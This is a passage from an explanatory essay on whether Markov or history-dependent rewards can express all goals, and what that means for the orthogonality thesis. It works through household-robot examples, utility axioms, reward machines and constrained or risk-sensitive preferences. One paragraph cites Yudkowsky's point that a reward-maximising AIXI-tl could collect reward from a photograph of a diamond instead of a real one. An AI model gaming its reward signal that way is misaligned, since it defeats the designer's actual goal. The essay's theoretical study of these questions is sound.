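The payments add up to 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, which is the utility of the whole evening. This always works, because every utility between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

The symbol ε stands for the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0. On another evening the robot waits twice before feeding, and the utilities run −1, −3 and 7 as the cat gets hungrier and finally eats. The rewards are the changes in utility, −1, −2 and 10, which total 7. Filling the bowl at the third check gives a reward of 10 on this evening and −6 on the other, although the camera shows the same cat beside the same empty bowl both times.

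The negative payments are essential. If the owner paid for increases in utility and ignored decreases, the robot would lose nothing by overfeeding. Abel and Ho describe a runner who is training for a marathon and rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to keep improving and slipping back forever.

The recipe works the same way when outcomes depend on chance. If a policy leads to the evening worth 4 half the time and the evening worth 7 the other half, the expected total payment and the expected utility are both 5.5. The sums above leave out discounting, but the owner can compensate by scaling up later payments, since the history shows how many steps have passed. With γ at 0.9, the third payment would be −6 / 0.81, or about −7.4.

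The recipe needs a utility function, which not all preferences have. The standard conditions for having one are the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which Bowling and colleagues apply to finite histories and gambles over them. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if, say, the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes the agent indifferent between the banana and a toss for the other two.

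Preferences obey all four axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function represents them. Bowling and colleagues say that, given the axioms, the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" if the reward may depend on the whole history. A longer memory doesn't solve the separate problem of preferences that break an axiom.

The recipe shows that the challenger can't infer a limit on all reward from a limit on Markov reward. If an agent's preferences about the course of events satisfy the axioms, some reward expresses them, whether the agent cares about paperclips, cats or languages. If there are goals that no intelligent agent can hold, their dependence on the past isn't enough to explain why.

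A reward that depends on the past can still be called Markov if the state is history-augmented, meaning that its description of the present includes everything that has happened so far, or a summary of it. The reward then depends only on the current state. The robot's note added a small piece of history to the two-room state, and the recipe adds the complete record.

More memory doesn't help with the nursery that the robot never enters, though, because no reward can distinguish two policies that produce identical records. Bowling and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a preference between histories must rank two policies equally if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities.

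### The condition that Markov reward adds

Bowling and colleagues also worked out exactly what a preference must satisfy, beyond the four axioms, for a Markov reward to express it. They call the extra condition temporal γ-indifference. Suppose A and B are possible futures, and t is a single step that could come before either of them. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

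where t·A means t followed by A. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. It may depend on the step t, but it has to be the same for every pair of futures.

For example, suppose an evening spent sweeping the kitchen is worth 4 more than an evening spent sweeping the hall. If the robot first charges for ten minutes in both cases, and the discount for charging is 0.9, the difference must be 3.6. Adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can't make the worse one better than the other.

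The formal version of the axiom uses gambles because a preference by itself contains no numbers to subtract. Suppose, for simplicity, that the discount is 1. A fair coin will decide between futures A and B, and the step t has to come before one of them. The agent must not care which one t delays, even if it likes A far more than B.

It isn't hard to see why a Markov reward brings this condition with it. Such a reward pays some amount r(t) for the step t, and then the discounted value of whatever follows:

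u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

The reward r(t) is the same whether A or B comes next, so it cancels when we take the difference. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, that some Markov reward expresses any preference satisfying the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference. They give an efficient algorithm for finding one.

The parents' wish violates the condition. Let A be the robot speaking English in the nursery and B be the robot speaking Welsh there. If the robot has just spoken Welsh in the kitchen, the parents prefer A, so u(A) − u(B) must be positive. If it has just spoken English there, they prefer B, so the same difference must also be negative. A discount of 0 after either word doesn't help, because the parents would then have to be indifferent about what the toddler hears next.

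A reward that depends on history avoids the problem because it can assign one value to English in the nursery when it follows Welsh and another when it follows English. The recipe therefore needs only the four axioms.

To turn the 2021 theorem into a limit on minds, someone would have to argue that intelligent agents must obey temporal γ-indifference. This condition closely resembles Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's older "Memoryless" condition, which requires that, for any given step, an agent prefers A to B after the step if and only if it prefers A to B before it. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the four axioms, the two conditions are equivalent if discounts may be larger than 1.

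This condition seems much too strong as a requirement on intelligent agents. Someone who has just repaid a loan doesn't want to repay it again, and that isn't irrational. The challenger might object that the loan is part of the person's current situation, since the bank balance and the lender's records have changed. That's fair, but then a preference can satisfy the condition under one description of the world and violate it under another, even though neither the preference nor the person's intelligence has changed.

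Abel and Ho treat Markov reward as one of many languages for goals. They list eleven, including temporal logic and programs that compute rewards, and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. The great advantage of Markov reward is that it works with dynamic programming, the standard method of computing good policies by working backwards from later rewards to earlier ones. This is a good reason for engineers to use it, but it doesn't show which goals are possible.

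### When every behaviour has a goal

The most serious objection to this argument is that it proves too much, since it makes every policy optimal for some reward, even a policy that responds differently to every possible history. The reward is 1 at each step where the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always earns the maximum, a total of 10 when γ is 0.9, and any departure that actually happens lowers the total.

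A cleaning robot with a loose cable might drive into the skirting board, back off and drive into it again until its battery is flat. There is a reward function that gives 1 for each of these movements, and under it the robot's faulty behaviour is optimal.

Armstrong remarked that any agent making finitely many decisions can count as maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about coherence, which means having preferences that fit together. Any behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above all others.

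The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point prominent by using it against a common argument that advanced AI systems will have goals. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, on the grounds that coherence may push agents towards having goals even if it doesn't logically guarantee that they have any.

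That dispute is about which systems will have goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which goals a system could have. But Shah's first step raises a difficulty for anyone who defends the thesis by appealing to full histories. If every behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal, then "an intelligent agent could hold this goal" means only that an intelligent agent could behave in this way, which is less interesting than what Bostrom meant.

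If we infer an agent's goal from whatever it does, it is also hard to say what intelligence would be. Bostrom describes intelligence as skill at working out means to ends, and skill requires the possibility of failure. But if the goal always matches the behaviour, no agent can fail. A robot that forgets to feed the cat would count as having achieved the goal of not feeding it. Bowling and colleagues had the same worry about treating a list of acceptable policies as a goal.

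This is a good objection to the claim that an agent has a goal whenever its behaviour maximises some reward. It is a much weaker objection to history-dependent goals in particular, because Markov rewards have the same defect. Any policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is optimal under a Markov reward that gives 1 when the action matches the policy's choice and 0 when it doesn't. If the robot's loose cable produces the same movement whenever the robot is in the same position, a Markov reward of this kind fits that movement too. Allowing rewards to depend on history adds more empty goals to the many that Markov rewards already allow.

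If a reward that merely copies a policy doesn't count as a goal, a great many Markov rewards don't count either, and we need another way to tell which rewards correspond to goals. We should then apply that test to the parents' wish as well.

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences, including preferences between gambles that the agent may never face, and derive a reward from them, whereas the copying trick starts with behaviour and invents a preference to fit it. The parents can say, without watching any robot, that they would rather have one language in each room for certain than take a 50 per cent chance of Welsh everywhere. Nothing about the robot with the loose cable suggests that it has preferences between gambles.

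### What separates a goal from a description of behaviour

Plausibly, a goal must be more compact than the behaviour it explains. A robot that will speak 20 words, each in Welsh or English, could have any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 histories when it chooses a word. An arbitrary policy needs a separate instruction for each history. "Match this policy" sounds like a short goal only because it leaves those instructions out. Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity already excludes the extreme cases, and Abel and Ho list description length among the open questions for a theory of goals.

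Compactness isn't enough to make something a goal, since "keep driving forwards" is compact and the broken robot still doesn't seem to want anything. Abel and Ho suggest two further marks of a goal. It controls behaviour rationally, by directing the agent towards whatever makes success more likely. It is also compositional, meaning that it combines systematically with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch, because the new belief combines with the goal she already has.

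Psychologists use a similar idea to find out whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. In one kind of experiment, known as reward devaluation, a rat learns to run to a particular place in a maze for water, and the experimenter then moves the water. Two rats that behaved identically until then may now behave differently. If a rat stops running to the old place after very little further training, that is evidence that it had been after the water. If it keeps going back, it seems to have acquired only a habit.

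We can do much the same with the broken robot by swapping the wires to its motor, so that the command for "forwards" makes it roll backwards. If it had wanted to hit the skirting board, and could tell what had happened, it would give the opposite command or turn round. Instead, it sends the same signals as before and backs away across the room. The reward for hitting the skirting board fitted its movements only while the wiring stayed the same.

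Abel and Ho say that control of rational behaviour and compositionality aren't necessary and sufficient conditions for being a goal. Some cases will be borderline, such as an animal that adjusts to some changes and not to others. But the conditions separate clear cases of goals from mere descriptions of behaviour, and neither requires that a goal ignore the past.

### The parents' wish as a test case

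The wish is easily compact enough. It takes one sentence to state and one bit to track, however many words the robot speaks.

The note also works if the surroundings change. Suppose the family moves to a flat where the robot goes wherever it's needed, sometimes visiting the kitchen three times before it sees the nursery. In the old house, the rule "change language every time you speak" would have been enough. In the flat, a robot following that rule would soon speak both languages in the kitchen. The parents' wish for one language in each room still applies, and the note still contains enough information for the robot to follow it. If the robot's first conversation is in the nursery, it should write down the other language, because the note needs to record the kitchen's language.

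A version of the rat experiment is also possible. Suppose the toddler's bed moves to the old study, which becomes the new nursery. A robot that merely had the habit of speaking English in a certain room would keep doing so in the empty room, while a robot with the parents' goal would speak English in the study as soon as it learned that the bed had moved.

A goal can also combine with other goals. Suppose the parents want one language spoken in the kitchen and the other in the nursery, but don't mind which goes where. They also want everyone in a room to be able to follow the conversation, and a Welsh-speaking grandmother who has little English will do most of the cooking. Together, these facts leave only one arrangement, with Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery. A robot that understood all this before it first spoke could work out the answer, though neither wish alone implies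 it.

Simply combining the acceptable behaviours would not have worked. If we average the parents' two arrangements by having the robot toss a coin each time it speaks, the toddler hears both languages in both rooms. Abel and Ho make this point with a rat that wants a large cheese and, on the way, one of two small cheeses. One route passes the small blue cheese and the other passes the small pink one. The average of the two routes runs straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones, whereas a rat that combined the goals would plan a route past all three. Behaviours don't combine the way goals do, which is another reason not to identify a goal with a policy.

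So the parents' wish passes every test that the broken robot fails. Two people already hold it, and they can notice that the bed has moved, revise their plans when the grandmother arrives and recognise failure when they hear Welsh in both rooms. Unless something particular to machines prevents them from keeping one bit and consulting it, intelligence doesn't rule out this goal.

The same tests can give a less obvious result for the arbitrary policy with its million instructions. A machine may happen to follow the list, but that alone doesn't give it a goal. Another machine might store the list, protect it from damage, and find a second loudspeaker when the first one breaks so that it can continue with the next word. It would be reasonable to say that this machine wants to recite the list. That goal would be very strange, but Bostrom's thesis was meant to cover strange goals, provided that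 the agent can store them. Both machines could have the same history-dependent reward, 1 for each correct word, but they differ in how they respond when something gets in the way.

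## The case that the limit falls on the designer and not on the agent

The parents want one language in each room, and the robot works for reward. Whether a robot can have the parents' goal is a separate question from whether the parents can convey it through numerical rewards. Abel and colleagues present their 2021 theorem as a result about conveying goals, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that it limits the designer rather than the agent. This reply doesn't depend on how much the robot remembers.

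### Alice and Bob

In the thought experiment that accompanies the theorem, Alice has a task in mind that Bob, a learning agent, might do for her. She can't give Bob the task directly, so she writes a reward function, and he learns from the rewards. In their plain-language account, Abel and colleagues let Alice think of her task in almost any form, such as the words "balance this pole" or a picture of the winning positions in chess.

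Abel and colleagues separate the question of what a task is, which concerns what the designer, Alice, has in mind, from the question of which signal she can send to convey it to the agent, Bob. They suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question only, so that reward is a language Alice uses to address Bob.

Abel and colleagues also start with a task, such as a set of acceptable policies, and then show that sometimes no Markov reward conveys it. In the story, Alice has the task in mind before anyone asks whether a reward can express it. It would be odd to conclude from the theorem that nobody can have such a task in mind. Alice is imaginary, so her story doesn't prove that minds like hers exist, but the parents are real examples.

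The challenger might answer that Alice must have got her own goal from a reward, perhaps one inside her brain. If so, that reward depends on the past, because she prefers English in the nursery after Welsh in the kitchen, and Welsh in the nursery after English in the kitchen. The theorem doesn't rule out rewards that depend on the past.

Some of Alice's difficulties have nothing to do with which goals are possible. If she can use any numbers as rewards, an efficient algorithm will find her a suitable reward whenever one exists. If she has the same goal but must choose from a finite list of values, such as three buttons for "good", "bad" and "neutral", Abel and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

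Alice may also reward things she doesn't want. Abel and colleagues credit Sorg with observing that a reward can define the task or can serve as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Someone teaching a robot to reach the nursery might give it a small reward for each step down the corridor without caring about the corridor itself.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, adds a practical use for the negative result. When the algorithm finds no reward for a task, Alice learns that the state description may be too poor for Bob to learn the task. She can then improve the description and keep the task.

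### The mother's notebook

Bowling and colleagues make a related distinction between *subjective* and *objective* goals. With a subjective goal, the agent can work out the reward from its own latest observation. With an objective goal, a designer has her own stream of observations and sends the agent a numerical reward. She can see more than the agent does, and her observations can include the agent's actions.

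The theorem about Markov reward also applies to this second case. If the designer's preferences about her own observations satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that expresses them and depends only on her latest observation. The same reward may look history-dependent to the agent, so whether a reward is Markov depends on whose observations we mean.

Suppose the mother now keeps the note and the robot has no memory. The robot can tell only which room it is in, so it has only the four original policies. The mother writes down the language of the first word and, by the same rule as before, rewards each later word that fits the arrangement the first one started.

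The four policies have the same values as when the robot carried the note, so the two acceptable ones still tie for the highest value. If the mother threw away her note and rewarded only the current word in the current room, she could not express her wish.

Bowling and colleagues describe the general version of this in an appendix. A designer's states may contain more than she needs to predict what happens next, including a small machine that tracks the past and defines a reward the agent would see as non-Markov. Such devices are usually called reward machines, the name used in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine is a finite automaton. It has a limited number of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and assigns reward according to its current state. With one state it can express any Markov reward. The mother's notebook amounts to a reward machine with three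 states: blank, Welsh and English.

The robot doesn't need a memory here because a fixed habit is enough to satisfy the parents. If it always speaks Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery, only the person judging it has to remember what it spoke earlier.

Learning the habit may be harder. The robot could try each of its four policies for a few days and keep the one with the highest total. But suppose the mother starts a new note every morning, and the robot chooses its words at random and records the average reward for each word in each room. English in the nursery is rewarded on the half of the days that began with Welsh, and Welsh is rewarded on the other half. The averages are the same, so the robot learns nothing from them. The mother's memory is enough to rank the robot's policies correctly, but it doesn't make every method of learning work.

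Real teachers often behave more like the mother with her notebook than like the memoryless designer in the theorem. Abel and colleagues cite an experiment in which MacGlashan and colleagues found that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not only its current state.

### Agents that see less than their designers

Some tasks require the agent to know what the designer remembers. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where people and items are, but it can't tell one person from another or remember whom it has served. On its own, it learns to bring one item to anybody, by the shortest route.

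Whoever is in charge of the party also wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and minors to get no alcohol. The "restraining bolt", named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do, tracks each guest's identity, age and deliveries. It gives the robot extra reward when events satisfy these requirements.

Extra reward alone would not work, because a robot that always responds the same way to what it observes can't serve a guest once and then move on. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also give the robot a number that encodes how far the party has got. The robot doesn't find out anyone's name or age, but it can now act differently before and after a delivery. In a simulation with two guests and four deliveries, it learned to follow the rule.

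They did the same with the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The agent's description of the game covered the paddle and the ball but not the bricks. The bolt tracked the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. One version of the agent could only move, while another could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to satisfy the requirement, with different policies.

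These experiments are good evidence that a designer can convey more than a Markov reward on the agent's own state would allow, but weaker evidence about the goals the agents held. The designer's goal concerned minors, but the party guests sat in known places, so the robot needed to learn only which drinks earned reward at which seats. If a child and an adult swapped seats after training, the robot would probably take the wine to the child.

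### What it would take to refute the thesis

The theorem covers only Markov rewards, but the orthogonality thesis is about what *some* possible agent could want. To refute the thesis, a challenger would have to show that there are goals no possible agent could have, however it was designed.

A limit on agents that run on Markov rewards is no reason to think that every other kind of agent has the same limit.

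Yudkowsky writes on the Alignment Forum that the orthogonality thesis is a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal somewhere in the space of designs, not a claim about every architecture. He gives AIXI-tl as an example of an architecture with restricted goals.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI initially treats every computable environment and reward function as possible, with simpler ones exponentially more likely. It then acts to maximise expected reward, and no other agent can expect more under the same starting assumptions. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

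Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to care about creating huge diamonds in the world would be hard. If it were rewarded whenever its camera showed a diamond, it could get the same reward from a good photograph of one. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the orthogonality thesis, because a different design might care about the diamonds.

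This restriction is separate from the Markov one. AIXI allows any computable reward, including rewards that depend on the past, so it could learn to speak one language in each room if its reward followed the mother's rule. An architecture can therefore severely limit an agent's goals without imposing the limit in the theorem.

Armstrong cites AIXI for nearly the opposite purpose, as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. Armstrong and Yudkowsky can both be right if they count different things as goals. Armstrong pairs each measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it, while Yudkowsky asks whether the agent would care about anything besides the signal.

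Researchers can also change the architecture. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, roughly one whose value depends very little on the very distant future, and proves that an optimal policy exists for every such function. This mathematical result about an ideal agent doesn't explain how to build one, but it shows that working from a reward signal was a feature of the original design and not a requirement of optimal planning.

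Yudkowsky also has a more general argument. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one of them to have a given property. He concedes that this applies to any property, not only to goals. It also wouldn't help if the property were impossible, since no mind could have it, however many there were. Producing an agent that has the goal would be a better argument.

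### A planner that never receives a reward

Imagine a robot that nobody has trained with rewards. Its programmer gave it a map of the house, a way of listing possible plans, and a rule for scoring them. The rule gives a plan 1 if the toddler hears one language in the kitchen and the other in the nursery, and 0 otherwise. The robot lists its plans, scores each one as a whole, and carries out the first that scores 1.

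If the robot expects four conversations, alternating between the kitchen and the nursery, it has 2⁴ = 16 plans to consider. Here are four of them, with W for Welsh and E for English:

| Plan | Kitchen | Nursery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, W, W, W | W, W | W, W | 0 |
| W, E, W, E | W, W | E, E | 1 |
| W, E, E, W | W, E | E, W | 0 |
| E, W, E, W | E, E | W, W | 1 |

The other twelve plans all score 0. The robot finds the plan W, E, W, E first and speaks Welsh in the kitchen. Then somebody shuts the door, and the robot learns that the next conversation will also be in the kitchen, followed by two in the nursery.

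If the robot kept to its list, it would now speak English in the kitchen and fail. Instead, it plans again, using its record of the Welsh it has already spoken to score the eight ways of continuing. Only speaking Welsh again in the kitchen and then English twice in the nursery scores 1.

This robot seems to have the parents' goal, in as demanding a sense as we could want from such a simple machine. When circumstances change, it changes its behaviour and keeps the result the same. No Markov reward on the two rooms expresses this goal, but that doesn't affect the robot, because it doesn't use one.

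The objection that the score is just a reward under another name fails because the robot would still have a goal that no Markov reward on the rooms expresses. The method of Bowling and colleagues would turn the score into a series of rewards for changes in utility, but those rewards would depend on the history.

A better objection is that the robot isn't very intelligent. It can plan four sentences in a house with two rooms, while the orthogonality thesis is about agents that could easily outthink us. With 20 conversations, the robot would have 1,048,576 plans, and listing them all would soon become impractical as the number of conversations grew.

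The answer is to improve the robot's map and search method and leave its scoring rule alone. Of the skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence, prediction depends on the map and planning depends on the search, while the scoring rule supplies the goal. A person paid a million dollars for each day that every room kept to one language would pick a language for each room and make sure everyone stuck to it, without listing a million plans. A robot with a better search method could do the same.

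To rebut this reply, the challenger would have to show that good maps and good searches stop working when the scoring rule depends on the past. Yudkowsky makes a similar demand of people who think that every AI will come to value all sapient life. They would have to claim that an ideal decision procedure, which works for any goal, can be made efficient only for the goal they favour. It's hard to see why maps and searches would fail for a rule that requires remembering one word.

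### Goals that people could build into a machine

Still, the planner's intelligence is only an assumption. Nobody knows how to write a superb map of the world by hand, and reinforcement learning may turn out to be the only practical way to produce a very capable agent. In that case, it would matter little that a hand-built planner with the parents' goal is possible in principle.

Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis would survive this discovery, since he claimed only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. The discovery would matter more for Armstrong's version. Armstrong argues first that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AIs, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence we could build directly or indirectly.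 A limit on training methods could be a problem for the second and third claims, but not for the first.

The limit on Markov rewards would be a problem only if training had to use a Markov reward on a state that left out the relevant past. Designers who use reinforcement learning can keep records, build reward machines and give the agent a number that tracks the current status. They often choose bad rewards, but the limit doesn't make this unavoidable.

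People could also build the planner indirectly. Suppose that training an AI on ordinary rewards, such as 1 for every program that passes its tests, makes it an excellent programmer. The parents could ask it to write the planner, including the map and the search that humans couldn't write. The scoring rule would take only a few lines of code. Even if reinforcement learning were the only route to intelligence, the planner would still be an intelligent agent with a goal that nobody had expressed as a Markov reward.

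Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a more worrying limit, if Yudkowsky is quoting him correctly. Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful agent that reflects on itself and has limited computing power, though he doesn't think this is the most likely possibility. One reason might be that when such an agent retrains parts of itself, it can check the results only against direct functions of its sense data.

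If Christiano's worry is right, it's a real restriction on what people could build, but it would rule out different goals than the theorem does. The parents' wish is about which words the toddler hears in which room, and a robot with a microphone and a record of its movements could check that. If the state includes the paperclips, a Markov reward can easily express the goal of making as many as possible, including in places the agent will never observe, but a check on sense data can't cover that goal. Yudkowsky notes that the goals people couldn't give an agent might include the ones that are good for humans, so this would be bad news rather than a reassuring failure of orthogonality.

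### Instructions, demonstrations and comparisons

So far, Alice has had to communicate with Bob through numbers. But the parents can state their wish in one sentence, and a robot that understands the sentence doesn't need a reward to know what they mean. Bowling and colleagues mention other ways for a designer to express her preferences, including demonstrating the behaviour she wants and ranking trajectories.

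Neither of these avoids the limit automatically. Suppose the parents demonstrate their wish by speaking Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery on Monday, then swap the languages on Tuesday. A robot with no memory that copies what people say in each room will speak each language half the time in both rooms. A robot that takes account of what it said earlier can reproduce either day's pattern.

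Another approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to work out what reward the demonstrator is maximising. If the program considers only Markov rewards on the rooms, any reward that makes both demonstrated patterns optimal will still make Welsh everywhere optimal too.

Comparisons have the same problem. The parents could listen to recordings of pairs of evenings and say which they prefer. A program can learn to agree with them if it gives each recording a single score, but not if it gives a separate score to each word in each room and adds up the results, no matter how many recordings the parents listen to.

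Companies that build large language models combine these methods by training a model first on examples of good answers, and then on people's comparisons of finished answers or on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. Users then state their tasks in ordinary language. A score for a finished answer can depend on how its parts fit together, much as the parents' judgement depends on the whole evening.

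The model also uses the earlier text, up to some maximum length, to choose the next word. If a user asks for questions in one language and answers in the other, and doesn't mind which is which, the earlier text shows which arrangement the model chose. The current state therefore already contains the part of the history that matters, so the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with this request.

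The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, though, and a robot told to keep the languages apart might do so only because it wants to do what the parents ask. If the parents changed their minds and asked for Welsh everywhere, this robot would switch at once, whereas the planner would keep looking for plans that score 1.

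## Preferences that no reward can express even with the full history

A reward that depends on the full history can express any preference that has a utility function, but some preferences have none. This would hardly matter in a world without chance, where an agent only has to compare whole histories. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories. Once the agent compares gambles, its preferences must also satisfy independence and continuity to have a utility function. Most of the goals that a full-history reward can't express involve gambles. The others involve options that the agent doesn't rank, or facts that no history contains.

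### A limit on an average

Suppose the household robot has three ways to spend the toddler's bedtime:

| Plan | Rooms cleaned | Change in toddler's sleep (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| X: vacuum | 1 | −1 |
| Y: stay still | 0 | 0 |
| Z: read a story | 0 | 1 |

The parents want as many clean rooms as possible, as long as the toddler's expected sleep doesn't decrease. They prefer Y to X because X breaks this limit.

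Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin and reads the story on tails. If the robot vacuums on heads, it cleans half a room on average, and the expected change in sleep is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. If it stays still on heads, it cleans nothing and the toddler gains half an hour of sleep on average. Both plans stay within the limit, so the parents prefer the one that cleans more.

The parents' preferences break independence. They prefer Y to X, but they prefer a toss between X and Z to a toss between Y and Z. No utility function can represent both preferences, because if u(Y) is greater than u(X), then ½u(Y) + ½u(Z) is greater than ½u(X) + ½u(Z). X, Y and Z can be complete histories of the evening, so keeping a more detailed record makes no difference.

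Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity. The parents prefer the toss between X and Z to Y, and Y to X. Continuity requires that they like some mixture of the toss and X exactly as much as Y. But the toss only just meets the limit, so any extra chance of X makes it unacceptable and therefore worse than Y. The toss alone is better than Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y.

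The difficulty arises because the limit applies to an average. If the parents cared about what actually happened over a week, they could score the week by the number of clean rooms if the toddler's total sleep had not fallen, and give it −10 if it had. That score is a utility function over histories, so a reward can express it. When the limit applies to the average, the vacuuming that the robot actually did can be acceptable partly because it might have read a story instead.

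Skalse and Abate prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider goals that combine several Markov rewards according to some rule. If a single Markov reward can rank all policies as the rule requires, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Pursuing one reward while limiting the expected total of another is not a weighted sum. They show that no Markov reward expresses this goal unless the limit makes no real difference (for example, because every policy meets it) or the two rewards rank all policies alike.

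The same theorem rules out the goal of maximizing the smallest of several expected totals, which people sometimes have. A parent with one sweet and two children may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the sweet to either child outright. The toss gives each child half a sweet on average, while a direct gift leaves one child with none. A utility function over who gets the sweet can't rank the toss above both gifts, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two gifts.

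### Strict priorities

Some parents might want the toddler's risk of injury to be as low as possible, and care about clean rooms only when choosing between equally safe plans. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such preferences in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble.

These parents prefer a clean house to a dirty one, and a dirty house to an injury. Continuity requires a mixture of a clean house and an injury that they like exactly as much as a dirty house. No such mixture exists, because they like a dirty house more than any mixture that includes a chance of injury, but less than a clean house with no chance of injury.

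The parents' preference about the future can ignore the past completely, so adding memory doesn't help. Expressing the preference requires a second number. Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone who keeps the other three axioms and drops continuity can still use expected utility, provided that each utility is a list of numbers and the agent compares lists in dictionary order, using later numbers only to break ties. For Safety First, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough. A safe outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets −1 followed by 0. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of injury then has −0.1 as its first number, so it ranks below any plan with a smaller chance.

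If a single reward includes a penalty for injury, no penalty is large enough to make the robot choose the safe plan at every possible risk. Suppose the robot can clean one room with no risk, or 100 rooms with a one-in-a-million chance of an injury. If the penalty equals the reward for cleaning w rooms, the risky plan has an expected value of 100 − w/1,000,000 rooms, so w must exceed 99 million for the robot to choose the safe plan. If the chance of injury falls to one in a billion, w must exceed 99 billion.

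In a single finite environment, however, a large enough fine reproduces the best policy. The robot has a limited number of deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them and a largest difference in cleaning. If the fine is bigger than the largest cleaning difference divided by the smallest risk difference, a safer policy always scores higher than a riskier one. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

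Skalse and Abate nevertheless prove that a single Markov reward can't express strict priorities, except in degenerate cases. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including random ones, which can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. They set this demanding standard because a learning program in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it might find.

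Strict priorities are easier to pursue than limits on averages. In the bedtime example, the best policy was to toss a coin. In other constrained problems, the best fixed policy depends on where the agent is likely to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with strict priorities, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state if the environment is finite and the discounts are below 1. To find it, a robot can keep only the safest actions in each state and choose among them by how much they help with the cleaning.

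Shakerinava and colleagues also illustrate the difference with an agent that has to get past a dangerous region to reach a target. With a penalty for danger, the agent takes a short cut through the edge of the region. It may do the same under a limit that permits some risk. If safety has strict priority, it goes all the way round. They concede that goals which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Parents who gave the toddler's safety strict priority, for example, would never carry her downstairs to see her grandmother if staying upstairs were even slightly safer.

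### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate use the example of someone who would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. One way to model this caution is to have the agent maximise the expected square root of its total, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

A designer can't get this caution by rewriting a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus a fixed amount. A square root doesn't have that form, and neither do the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic formulas that economists use for caution. The theorem includes trajectories that are impossible in a particular environment. If the agent can never return to an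 earlier state, a suitable reward may exist for that environment, though it may not work in others.

Adding the running total to the state fixes this. The reward can then be the change in the square root of the total, in line with the history-based construction of Bowling and colleagues. An agent that has nothing and earns 5 gets a reward of √5, or about 2.24. An agent that already has 4 and earns 5 gets √9 − √4 = 1. The same method works for any goal of maximising the expected utility of the total.

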